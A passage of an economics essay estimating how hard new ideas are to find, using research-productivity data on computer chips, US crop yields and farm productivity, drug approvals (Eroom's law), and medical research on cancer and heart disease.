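However, much of the recent increase in transistors per chip comes from larger chips. Zhang reports that transistor density now takes more than three years to double, and Burg and Ausubel observed that growing chip area was making up for slower miniaturisation. The extreme case is a Cerebras chip with 1.2 trillion transistors, which is 56 times the size of the largest graphics processor of its day. Most of its advantage in transistors comes from its size, but counting it would suggest that Moore's law had accelerated.

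The value of β since then depends on the measure used and on how fast research effort has grown. The table assumes that the doubling time of density lengthened from 33 months in 2010 to three and a half years in 2020. It gives the resulting β for several rates of effort growth, next to the β for transistor counts that kept doubling every two years.

| Growth of research effort per year | β for density | β for transistors per chip |
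|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6.8% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.29 |

If effort kept growing at its old rate, β for density rose from 0.27 to about 0.41. That would be a large proportional increase, but smaller than the differences between neighbouring waves in the Intel data, so it would not be good evidence of a break. Effort would have had to grow about 20% a year for β to reach 1, the point at which a fixed research staff's absolute gains in density would stop growing.

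A physical ceiling could still push β much higher. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that physical limits and rising costs both act on Moore's law and are hard to separate. According to Burg and Ausubel, the fundamental physical limits are many orders of magnitude beyond current manufacturing, but heat and expense may stop progress much sooner. They fitted one larger S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves, and it levels off after one or possibly two more waves, though six points are very little evidence for such a forecast. They also expected a new wave soon, perhaps funded by demand for AI chips. For the first few years, a permanent halt would look the same as the plateau before each earlier wave.

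## Crop yields

Crops are at the opposite end of the range from computer chips. Their yields grow much more slowly, and most published values of β for crops are much higher. Their record is also longer. Clancy, in *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, charts US corn yields back to 1886 and points out that corn has barely changed as a product in 150 years, so economists don't have to correct for quality as they do with microprocessors.

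### Four American crops

Bloom and colleagues studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat from 1969 to 2009, using the average US yield per planted acre as A. Bad weather reduces a harvest more than good weather increases it, so they smoothed the yields and then measured growth over the following five years.

Both measures count public and private American research. The narrow measure covers only research on seeds, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and storage.

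| | Seeds only: rise in effort | Research productivity, per year | β | With crop protection: rise in effort | Research productivity, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |

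Cotton stands out because its yield growth nearly tripled over the period, while yield growth fell by more than half for corn and by nearly half for wheat. If cotton yields had grown as fast at the start as at the end, the broad measure would give a β of about 1 instead of −0.9. The negative value therefore depends on a few slow years around 1970 and is poor evidence that cotton research follows a different law.

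### Why corn can have a β of 1 or 7

Clancy uses the same corn yields but counts all US agricultural research. Between 1980 and 2008, that research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150. Yield growth therefore fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Research productivity fell by a third while yields rose by half, which gives a β of 1, as is always the case when constant research effort adds the same number of bushels each year.

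The numbers are rounded, since 28 gains of 1.5 bushels add up to 42, not 50. In the longer essay on agriculture, Clancy puts the gain since 1970 at 38.5 bushels every 20 years, or about 1.9 a year. Using this figure instead does not change β.

If we count only seed research and assume it grew at its 40-year average of 7.8% a year, β becomes 1 + 7.8/1.45, or 6.4, since yields grew about 1.45% a year between 1980 and 2008. Both calculations use the same yields, so the entire difference in β comes from the measure of research effort. The published figure of 7.2 is a little higher because growth in Bloom and colleagues' smoothed yields slowed more than it would have if yields had risen in a straight line.

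Both counts can be accurate, because seed research is only one part of agricultural research and its share grew. Spending on seed research could therefore multiply while the total stayed flat. Pardey and Alston (2024), in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, note that new intellectual property rights over living things encouraged private companies to invest in plant breeding.

The better count depends on what raised the yields. If fertiliser, machinery and farm management caused much of the increase, the narrow count overstates β, because it leaves out research that was already large in 1969 and grew slowly. The total count errs the other way, because it includes research on cattle and other things that cannot raise corn yields. The true β for corn probably lies between 1 and 7.

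Estimates of research on the same crop can differ. Bloom and colleagues report a sixfold rise in research on wheat seeds. Alston and Pardey estimate that public and private spending on wheat breeding rose from just under $100 million a year in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, in 2019 prices. The number of scientists breeding wheat stayed near 200 throughout. With that head count, β for wheat is 1 if yields rose in a straight line, or about 1.8 if their growth slowed as much as Bloom and colleagues found, compared with the published figure of 6.8.

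How research is counted can also make β appear to change. According to Clancy, total agricultural research rose in the 1970s, stagnated from about 1980 and later rose again, while corn yields kept rising at a nearly constant rate in bushels. If research affected yields immediately, β would be above 1 in the 1970s, close to 1 during the stagnation and above 1 again afterwards.

### Before and after hybrid corn

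The clearest change in the trend of corn yields came before the data of Bloom and colleagues begin. Boussios, in *A Slowdown in U.S. Crop Yield Growth*, reports that corn and wheat yields were roughly flat from 1900 to 1945. Corn yields then rose by 1.9 bushels per acre a year until 2000. Because yields increased from 38.2 bushels per acre in 1950 to 152.6 in 2010, a yearly gain of 1.9 bushels was 5% growth at the 1950 level but about 1.2% at the 2010 level.

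Pardey and Alston describe the technologies behind the rise. Farmers in Iowa began planting hybrid corn, grown from crosses between inbred lines, in the early 1930s, but hybrids did not cover the whole country until the 1960s. Chemists learned to make cheap nitrogen fertiliser early in the century, but most American farms adopted it decades later, along with crop varieties bred to respond to it.

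Constant β and θ cannot explain this bend unless research effort also rose sharply in the 1940s. A large rise in θ is a more natural explanation, because hybrids and fertiliser made further breeding work more productive. Farmers adopted both over thirty years, so θ would have risen gradually, which can be mistaken for a lower β.

Research can be useful even when yields stay flat, as they did before 1940. Alston and Pardey cite work by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode on American wheat. Farmers were moving the crop north and west into harsher country while pests and diseases evolved, so they needed a steady supply of new varieties just to keep yields level. Such maintenance research increases S without increasing A.

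Genetically modified corn, which farmers first planted in 1996, produced no comparable change in the yield trend. Iowa Farm Bureau's *USDA Releases Delayed November WASDE after Skipping October Report* puts the trend since 1996 at 1.88 bushels a year, almost exactly the post-war rate. Yet by 2014 nearly 90% of US corn had a gene for resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate. Clancy explains that such genes mainly make weeds and insects cheaper to control, and that farmers will pay an extra $5 to $17 an acre for one of them. The narrow measure counts the research behind these seeds as effort, but yields don't reflect most of the benefit, so the estimate of β is too high.

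### Breaks and plateaus in yields

In *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013) found that linear trends generally describe past yields adequately for many crops besides American corn. They also found plateaus or abrupt slowdowns, including in East Asian rice and north-west European wheat. The affected crops and regions produce 31% of the world's rice, wheat and maize.

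It is hard to tell whether yields have stopped rising, because a few more harvests can change the result. In Germany, a model with a plateau initially fitted farm yields significantly better than a straight line, with breaks in 1999 for winter wheat and 1998 for winter rye. But *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* reports that the difference in fit was no longer significant after researchers added the 2013 and 2014 harvests.

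A slight dip in China's average rice and maize yields around 2000 to 2004 could similarly have been mistaken for a plateau at the time. Yields later recovered, and *Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents* reports that straight lines closely fit Chinese rice, maize and wheat yields from 1980 to 2024.

As with American TFP, the date of a break can depend on the kind of growth the researcher expects. *Yield growth patterns of food commodities* tests for breaks in an index of the calories harvested from many crops. All three tests find a break in 1993 when they use the index itself, which makes a constant absolute gain the benchmark. When they use its logarithm, which makes constant percentage growth the benchmark, only one test finds a break, in 1978.

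Boussios dates the latest proposed breaks in US yield trends to 2013 for corn and soybeans and 2015 for wheat, using harvests up to 2023. For corn and wheat, the yearly gains since those dates were less than half of what official forecasts assumed. But Boussios estimated the dates from the same data, which exaggerates the difference between the trends. Corn yields also change by an average of about 8.5 bushels from one year to the next, more than four times the yearly trend. With that much variation, a trend fitted to eleven harvests has a standard error of roughly 0.7 bushels a year, so even a halving from 2 bushels to 1 could be chance.

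The 2025 harvest weakens the case that growth in corn yields has slowed. Boussios's figures imply that corn would yield about 201 bushels per acre in 2033 on the old trend and about 186 on the slower one. Iowa Farm Bureau reports that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated the 2025 yield at 186.0 bushels, so yields reached the slower trend's 2033 level eight years early. One good harvest is not enough to rule out a slowdown, and the first survey-based forecast for 2026 adds little evidence because, as Ibendahl (2026) explains in *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Corn Yield*, it drew on the yields that farmers expected in August.

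### Weather, prices and farm inputs

Even a lasting slowdown in yields could have causes other than research getting harder. Boussios suggests that breeders may have favoured drought tolerance, which makes harvests steadier but may lower the average yield. Farmers may also be using less fertiliser and fewer other inputs per acre, and a warming climate may hold yields back.

Prices affect yields through the same choices. When corn is expensive relative to fertiliser, farmers have reason to apply more fertiliser, which raises yields without any new idea. High prices can also lead them to plant poorer land, which lowers the average yield. Changes in land use affect some crops more than others. In Germany, yields on farms fell further behind yields in official trials, probably in part because farmers shifted towards more productive crops.

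The spread of an old technology can look like a steady flow of new ones. If a better seed raises yields by 20% and a few more farmers adopt it each year, the national average climbs for decades and then levels off once every farmer uses it. The slowdown would appear long after the breeders finished their work. Boussios raises this as a possible cause of the recent slowdown in yield growth in the United States.

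Evidence from other countries makes this explanation more plausible. *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk* compares actual yields with attainable ones for ten crops between 1975 and 2010. The gap was closing on 84% of the world's rice land and 56% of its wheat land, which tended to precede stagnation. On over 60% of maize land, actual and attainable yields both grew steadily. Where the gap has closed, farmers can no longer gain by catching up, so average yields can grow only as fast as attainable ones. β for average yields would then rise even if breeders kept improving the best varieties at the same rate.

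Clancy reports that American farmers' use of fertiliser, adjusted for quality, more than tripled between 1948 and 2017, and their pesticide use rose more than fiftyfold from a low base. Part of the post-war rise in yields therefore came from applying more chemicals to each acre. TFP is a better measure than yields here because it subtracts the chemicals' contribution.

### The surge and slowdown in farm productivity

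Farm TFP has followed a different path from corn yields. Pardey and Alston measure its growth, which they call multifactor productivity because the data omit some inputs, over almost a century:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 0.83% |
| 1950–1990 | 2.12% |
| 1990–2007 | 1.16% |

In *A Century of U.S. Farm Productivity Growth*, Andersen, Alston and colleagues (2018) found a sizable, statistically significant slowdown in farm productivity growth. They strongly rejected the hypothesis that productivity grew at a constant percentage rate over the century. Pardey and Alston describe the recent slowdown as a return to normal after an unusual burst of growth.

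USDA economists long disputed that productivity growth had slowed. The Poultry Site's *Is US Agricultural Productivity Growth Falling?* (2015) describes a study of data from 1948 to 2011 that found an upward shift in TFP after 1985 and warned that comparing arbitrary decades can mislead. The USDA and academic data have since come closer together. According to Clancy, 20-year TFP growth in both series fell from about 40–50% in the earlier part of the record to 20–30% at the end. The decline starts in the 1990s in the academic series and in the 2000s in the USDA series.

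The surge would make β appear to rise sharply. Pardey and Alston report that public spending on agricultural research grew 3.3% a year after inflation between 1889 and 2014. If effort grew at that rate throughout and λ = 1, comparing the first two periods in the table, midpoint to midpoint, gives a β of about 0.6, and comparing the last two gives about 3.0. A forecaster in 1990 who knew only the first comparison would have expected much faster growth than farms achieved.

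A temporary boost to θ explains this pattern better than a lasting change in β. Tractors gradually replaced horses between the early 1900s and the 1970s, and hybrid seeds and farm chemicals had also spread by then. Machines brought their full benefit only after farms merged into larger units, a one-time reorganisation that Pardey and Alston judge was largely complete by 1980. Some of the measured gain therefore came from restructuring farms, and the end of that restructuring lowered TFP growth without making discovery harder.

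Much of the boost came from outside agriculture. Productivity surged in the rest of the economy about two decades before it did on farms. Clancy also cites patent evidence that most of the ideas in agricultural inventions came from other fields. Figures for agricultural research spending leave out that work, so a productive period in chemistry or engineering can look like a fall in β for farms.

### Decades between research and harvest

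*Research Lags Revisited* argues that many economists underestimate how long research takes to affect production. Breeders need years to develop a variety, and farmers then take years to adopt it. Eventually pests adapt to the variety or a better one replaces it. Agricultural economists therefore relate productivity to a knowledge stock, a weighted sum of past research spending. One of the two most widely used versions counts research from the past 35 years, and the other counts research from the past 50. Clancy cites an estimate that the effect of research on productivity peaks after about 20 years.

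A simplified example shows how such lags can distort a test of β. Suppose the knowledge stock is average research effort from 10 to 30 years earlier, and A grows half as fast as the stock. Effort grows 4% a year until 1980 and then stays constant.

| Period | Growth of effort | Growth rate of A, start to end | β, ignoring the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 4% | 2% to 2% | 2 |
| 1980–1990 | 0% | 2% to 2% | 0 |
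| 1990–2000 | 0% | 2% to 0.9% | 5.6 |

The link between past research and productivity never changes, yet the estimate of β falls from 2 to 0 and then jumps to 5.6. By 2010 growth has stopped and the estimate is infinite. A break test would probably date the slowdown to the 1990s or 2000s, although the only event took place in 1980. With actual lags, which vary widely between technologies, the slowdown would be even more gradual.

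This example resembles American history. Agricultural research stagnated from about 1980, so with a 20-year lag we would expect productivity growth to slow from about 2000. Clancy finds that this fits the USDA series but not the academic one, in which the slowdown starts too early for the research stagnation to be the whole cause. The lag also means that some of the gains in corn yields between 1980 and 2008 must have come from the growing research budgets of earlier decades, so a constant budget might not sustain them.

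Alston and Pardey go further and argue that agricultural research productivity has not fallen over the long run. In their models, constant research spending eventually produces no growth because all of it goes into replacing obsolete knowledge, so growth slows when research budgets grow more slowly. But these models usually keep the weights on past research fixed, which in effect assumes that research productivity is constant. A good fit shows that this assumption is compatible with the data, but not that research has stayed equally easy. The models also cannot explain the mid-century surge, since Pardey and Alston find that growth in the knowledge stock slowed steadily from the 1920s or 1930s.

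Their more direct evidence concerns wheat breeding. American farmers adopted about four new wheat varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Relative to the stock of past research, the number of new varieties declined until the early 1990s, then levelled off and rose after about 2000. This shows that breeders became better at producing varieties. But wheat yields kept rising by only about the same amount each year, so each new variety was associated with a smaller gain in yield. Some of the extra varieties may have been bred to suit local conditions or resist new diseases, which would not raise the national trend.

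Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 492 studies that found the financial returns to agricultural research are as high as ever. High returns are compatible with a β well above zero. US farm output nearly tripled between 1949 and 2017, so at constant prices a 1% improvement became worth almost three times as much. The percentage gain from each dollar of research could therefore have fallen by nearly two-thirds without lowering the return.

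*Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture* (Alston and Pardey 2020) reports that US investment in agricultural research is stalling despite these returns. The share of public agricultural research aimed at raising productivity also fell, from about 69% in the early 1980s to 56% in 2007. With a 20-year lag, most of the effect of that shift would reach farms only in the 2020s, so slower yield growth then would not by itself be evidence of a higher β.

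## New drugs and lives saved by medical research

Like crop breeding, drug research takes many years to produce results, but its results are easier to count. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before companies can sell it in the United States, so economists can divide the number of approvals each year by the industry's research spending.

In 2012 Jack Scannell and co-authors reported that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a decline of 7.7% a year. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The 2012 paper put the total fall at about 80-fold, while Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts it at roughly 100-fold by 2010. Over sixty years, these are declines of 7.3% and 7.7% a year.

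Research productivity here means the number of new drugs, not a growth rate, per unit of research effort. This definition is enough to measure a decline rate but causes problems for β.

### How steady the decline was

Official spending figures allow a rough check of Eroom's law. American drug companies invested $159 million in research in 1959, or about $1.3 billion in 2017 prices, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A companion table, FRED's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, gives $65 billion for 2010. Spending therefore grew about 7.6% a year after inflation. According to Scannell, annual approvals stayed between 20 and 30 until around 2010, so the decline rate in Eroom's law is almost exactly the growth rate of research budgets.

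The yearly decline in any one decade can differ greatly from the long-run average. If approvals fall from 30 a year to 20 over ten years, that alone adds four percentage points to the yearly decline, and a rise from 20 to 30 subtracts four. Even with steady budget growth, the yearly decline in a given decade could have been anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

Estimates for shorter periods vary. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, or 6.5% a year. Their rate differs from Scannell's partly because they divide spending by skilled wages, which rose faster than prices. The industry analyst Bernard Munos estimated that the cost of a new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.75 billion in 2000 to $3.91 billion by about 2008, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *How to Save Your Drug Company*.

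| Period | Measure | Research productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2010 | Drugs per dollar, after inflation (Scannell) | −7.7% |
| 1970–2007 | Drugs per effective researcher (Bloom and colleagues) | −6.5% |
| 2000–2008 | Cost per drug, after inflation (Munos) | −10% |
| 2007–2014 | Drugs per effective researcher (Bloom and colleagues) | +11% |

The decline seems to have been steepest just before it stopped. Munos observed at the time that nothing companies had tried in sixty years had raised the average number of new drugs, and he thought their established strategies were unlikely to do so. Approvals, which had been flat over those sixty years, then roughly doubled in the next ten.

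Even before then, some economists thought the decline was exaggerated. *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?* argues that the spending figures ignore inflation in the cost of research, and that output had probably fallen less than the raw counts since 1996 implied. Dividing spending by wages deals with part of this objection. In their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues also try a wage that rises one percentage point a year faster, which lowers their estimate of the average decline for 1970 to 2015 from 3.5% a year to 2.5%.

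### Why drugs became more expensive to find

The 2012 paper gave four causes, which Scannell reviews in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The causes correspond to different terms of the research equation.

The first is competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the same medicine, often at around a tenth of the original price. These generic copies made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now. A new antidepressant has to be better than several cheap old ones. Scannell argues that ideas for such drugs may be no harder to find than before but are no longer worth pursuing, so companies turn to diseases where research has had less success, such as advanced Alzheimer's. This obstacle grows as successful drugs accumulate, so it belongs in the difficulty exponent β.

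Regulation is the second cause. The United States tightened its rules in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, and later drug scandals led to further requirements that regulators rarely relaxed. With stricter rules, each unit of research yields fewer approvals at any given level of knowledge, which amounts to a lower opportunity level, θ.

Companies also got into the habit of responding to setbacks with more money and staff, which they could afford while profits were high. The crowding exponent, λ, reflects any duplication of existing work by the extra staff. Bloom and colleagues, citing Akcigit and Liu, mention the related possibility that rival companies increasingly repeat one another's failed projects.

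The fourth cause is a misplaced faith in testing huge numbers of chemicals. Around 90% of projects that reach human trials fail, although nearly all worked in animals or cells. Scannell uses the term "predictive validity" for how closely the ranking of drugs in such laboratory models matches their ranking in human patients. In the interview, Scannell broadly accepts Lubroth's summary that raising the correlation between laboratory and clinical results by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times more candidates. A small fall in the quality of the models could therefore cancel the benefit of a huge fall in the cost of screening.

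Scannell thinks such a fall in quality has happened. Good models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to good drugs, which became cheap generics and removed the reason to keep using the models. The remaining models are of diseases that have few good drugs. On this account, each success lowers θ for later research, and data on approvals and spending are not enough to distinguish that from a high β.

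The same 7.7% could therefore have come from different mixes of causes in the 1960s and the 1990s. A straight line on the chart is no reason to expect that the mix stayed constant.

### The turn around 2010

In Bloom and colleagues' data, research productivity recovered after 2007, so that by 2014 it had fallen only 5-fold since 1970. Part of the recovery comes from the choice of end dates, since 2007 was the low point and 2014 had unusually many approvals. Drug research spending also stopped growing for a time, and was slightly lower in 2010 than in 2007 in FRED's inflation-adjusted figures.

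Approvals have stayed high since then, which suggests the turn was more than a few lucky years. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives the annual totals from 2021 to 2025 as 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46. They average 48, compared with the FDA's figure of 38 a year since 2007. *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026* (2026), a tracker by the software company IntuitionLabs, lists another 29 approvals by 24 July 2026, a pace of about 52 for the year.

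Research spending was about $50 billion in 2008, when the industry was getting perhaps 25 new drugs a year. Members of PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, spent $102 billion in 2021, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade*. If research productivity had kept falling 7.7% a year, that budget would have produced about 15 new drugs a year, by a rough calculation. Chance cannot explain the difference between 15 and the actual 48, so the decline rate almost certainly changed.

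Ringel, Scannell and co-authors argued in 2020 that the trend broke around 2010, mainly because, as Scannell summarises it, genetics made it easier to match the cause of a disease with the patients who have it. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, so researchers can build laboratory models that predict well what will happen in patients. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single faults matter less. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity*, list further possible reasons, including a greater willingness to look early for evidence against a project instead of pushing it forward.

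Data on failures offer some support. In *The Endless Frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues followed more than 45,000 projects between 1990 and 2017 and found that failure rates had recently fallen at every stage of human testing. Companies were also abandoning bad projects sooner, and more of these projects failed in the laboratory, where failure is cheap. Biotechnology companies accounted for most of the improvement in clinical trials.

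*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a later review, is more sceptical. It examines whether the turn is structural or transient, using financial data from the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It finds that efficiency has stabilised but too many drugs still fail in late-stage trials, and concludes that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive". The two findings on failure need not conflict, because Pammolli and colleagues' data end in 2017 and the later review covers six more years.

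### A jump followed by a slower decline

Figures for large companies suggest that part of the gain has already been lost. Schuhmacher and colleagues studied 16 firms that spent $1.5 trillion on research between 2001 and 2020 and brought out 251 new drugs. The table divides the firms' approvals in each five-year period by their spending in the same period and, because research takes years to produce an approval, also by their spending in the previous period. Spending is in current dollars.

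| | 2001–05 | 2006–10 | 2011–15 | 2016–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending ($ billion) | 250 | 391 | 424 | 477 |
| New drugs | 50 | 44 | 89 | 68 |
| Drugs per $ billion, same period | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Drugs per $ billion, previous period's spending | | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Without a lag, research productivity nearly doubles in the early 2010s and then falls by a third. With a five-year lag, the rise is less than 30% and the later fall more than cancels it. The size of the fall depends on the timing of approvals, since these firms had 22 in 2015 and only 8 in 2016. If seven of the 2015 approvals had come a year later, the fall without a lag would be about a fifth instead of a third.

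The pattern is similar for approvals across the whole industry. They averaged 36 a year from 2011 to 2015 and 48 from 2021 to 2025, a rise of about 30%. Spending by PhRMA members doubled between 2013 and 2021, a rise of about 70% after inflation. Research productivity therefore fell by about a quarter after the early 2010s, or roughly 3% a year. Scannell tells Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have been about flat since 2010, which fits a jump soon after 2010 followed by a slower decline.

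A single rise in θ would explain the jump but not the slower decline that followed. Spending grew almost 7% a year between 2013 and 2021, nearly as fast as before the turn. If θ had risen only once, approvals should have been flat again at a higher number, and research productivity should have fallen at nearly its old rate. Either θ kept rising, as it might if genetic methods spread gradually, or the average approval became a smaller advance.

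Some evidence supports the second possibility. Scannell reports that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose, partly because companies concentrated on rare diseases. Half of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 were for conditions affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Approvals and research spending have both doubled since 2008, so if the average new drug now reaches half as many patients, the total number reached is unchanged and the number reached per dollar has kept falling. But a drug for a rare disease may also help each patient far more, and neither a count of patients nor a count of drugs measures that.

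The approvals series also leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, which a different division of the FDA handles. It therefore excludes the Covid vaccines, probably the most valuable medicines of the period. Including vaccines, gene therapies and other products from that division raises the FDA's total for 2025 from 46 to 58.

The spending figures leave out more, because the survey by PhRMA (2022) covers only its members and excludes research that the foreign divisions of foreign-owned members carry out abroad. The share of approvals going to the 16 firms that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied fell from 76% in 2001 to 25% in 2020. Dividing all companies' drugs by the spending of mostly large companies makes research look more productive as small companies do more of the work. This could have made a slow decline look like a recovery. It is unlikely to have created the whole break, because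 the missing spending in 2021 would have had to be about twice the recorded spending to put research productivity back on its old trend.

Financial returns on drug research can move differently from the rate of discovery. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that the return the largest drug companies can expect on their research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. The estimates depend on sales forecasts for drugs in late-stage development, so the return dropped in 2022 partly because Covid products had been approved and left the calculation.

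Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug is a closer measure of research productivity. It rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, or nearly 3% a year after inflation. This is consistent with the slower decline in the approval figures. Spending may now be growing more slowly. According to the health-data company IQVIA, research funding stayed high in 2025 but was below its 2024 level, and growth in large companies' research budgets slowed.

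Scannell finds that financial returns stayed high until about 2000, because profits rose along with the cost of each drug, and then began to fall. The choice of measure therefore affects both the date and the direction of the break, since the trend in the number of new drugs changed in 2010, and for the better.

### Years of life saved

A count of drugs gives the same weight to a cure and a slight improvement on an existing pill. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measure how many years of life medical research saves, using cancer, breast cancer and heart disease. Their formula has three parts:

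years of life saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

They derive it from a simple case in which people face a constant risk δ₁ of dying from the disease and a constant risk δ₂ of dying from anything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(δ₁ + δ₂). A small percentage fall in δ₁ raises life expectancy by that percentage times the disease's share of deaths. The same three parts appear in more realistic versions where risks change with age.

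If a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each person who dies of it loses 20 years of life, and its death rate falls by 2% in a year, the gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years of life per 1,000 people. For cancer, the gain peaked at slightly more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

Research spending by disease is hard to obtain, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by counting scientific papers on each disease. They also make a narrower count of only the papers that report clinical trials.

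| | All papers: rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Trials only: rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

For heart disease, research productivity fell by almost the same factor as research effort rose, because the years of life gained annually rose and fell several times but had no large trend. For breast cancer, the annual gain shrank by over a quarter. For all cancers together, it nearly tripled, but effort grew faster, so productivity still fell.

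The measure of effort matters most for cancer, where research productivity falls by 0.6% a year if effort is measured by all cancer papers and by 5.1% if it is measured only by papers on clinical trials. Trial papers became about four times as common relative to other cancer papers. If doctors were simply testing more treatments in formal trials, counting only trIal papers exaggerates the growth of research. Papers are an uncertain measure of effort in any case, and other economists treat them as an output of research rather than an input.

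Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, a pattern the averages don't show. In 1985 there were more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial, and by 2006 there was just over one. That is a decline of roughly 10% a year, twice the average for the whole period. Productivity fell 4.8-fold from 1975 to 2006, which implies that it rose by about 60% between 1975 and 1985. For breast cancer, the figure dropped from around 16 years per trial in the mid-1980s to less than one.

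Bloom and colleagues suggest that new ideas in some fields may become easier to find at first and harder later. In the research equation, this would mean either that β starts below zero and later turns positive, or that θ rises for a time and then stops rising. Both explanations assume that the gains in survival were real, which needs to be checked first.

### Earlier diagnosis and delayed results

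For cancer, Bloom and colleagues calculate the death rate from five-year survival, the share of patients aged 50 and over who are still alive five years after diagnosis. This share can rise without anyone living longer. A patient who will die of cancer at 70 counts as a death within five years if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, but as a survivor if screening finds the same tumour at 63. Screening also raises the share by finding some tumours that would never have killed anyone.

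Even a modest effect of this kind could create a large hump. Suppose earlier diagnosis alone raised five-year survival from 50% to 53% over ten years. Their method would record an 8% fall in the death rate. Using the figures in the earlier example, that would add about 42 years of life per 1,000 people in each of those years, compared with a recorded peak of slightly more than 100. The false gain would end once most people had access to screening, and research productivity would then appear to fall sharply.

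Mammography spread in the United States during the 1980s and blood tests for prostate cancer around 1990, which fits the timing of the hump. How much of the hump screening explains is uncertain, since it also saves lives by allowing earlier treatment. The heart disease series avoids this bias because it uses deaths per head of population at ages 55 to 64, which do not depend on the date of diagnosis. Its weakness is that the death rate also falls when people stop smoking, even if medicine makes no progress.

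The delay between research and its effect on deaths is another reason for caution about the cancer results. Lichtenberg (2018) finds that cancers with more funded publications 9 to 15 years earlier caused fewer deaths before the age of 75. With that lag, the gains around 1990 came from papers published between about 1975 and 1981, but Bloom and colleagues divide them by the number of papers published in 1990. This mismatch would not affect the decline rate if the number of papers grew steadily, but it could move the peak by a decade if growth sped up or slowed down.

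Lichtenberg also estimates that in 2013, after both disease series end, past public and private research reduced the years of life that Americans lost to cancer before age 75 by 566,000. This one-year benefit came from many years of research, so it does not show whether the yield of new research had risen or fallen since 2006.

### Why medicine gives no comparable exponent

Bloom and colleagues do not publish a β for medicine because its value would depend on the units. A doubling of transistor density or crop yield has a clear meaning, but it is not obvious what it would mean for medicine to double.

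The next table shows the result of calculating β anyway. The calculation uses their 11-fold fall in drugs per researcher between 1970 and 2007, assumes 25 new drugs in each of those years, and sets λ = 1.

| Definition of A | Rise in log A | β |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs available, starting from 250 | 1.55 | 2.5 |
| Number of drugs available, starting from 1,000 | 0.65 | 4.7 |
| Each new drug raises A by 0.1% | 0.92 | 2.6 |
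| Each new drug raises A by 1% | 9.2 | 0.26 |

The same drug approvals and research give a β close to that of computer chips or above that of the whole economy, depending on the row. The data give no reason to prefer one row over another.

Life expectancy has the same problem, though it seems a more natural choice. Since 1950 American life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade at birth and 0.9 years per decade at age 65. If research effort had grown fivefold over sixty years while life expectancy rose at these rates, β would be about 12 at birth and about 6 at age 65. β is higher at birth because the gain, though twice as large in years, is a much smaller percentage of the starting level, which was nearly 70 years instead of 14.

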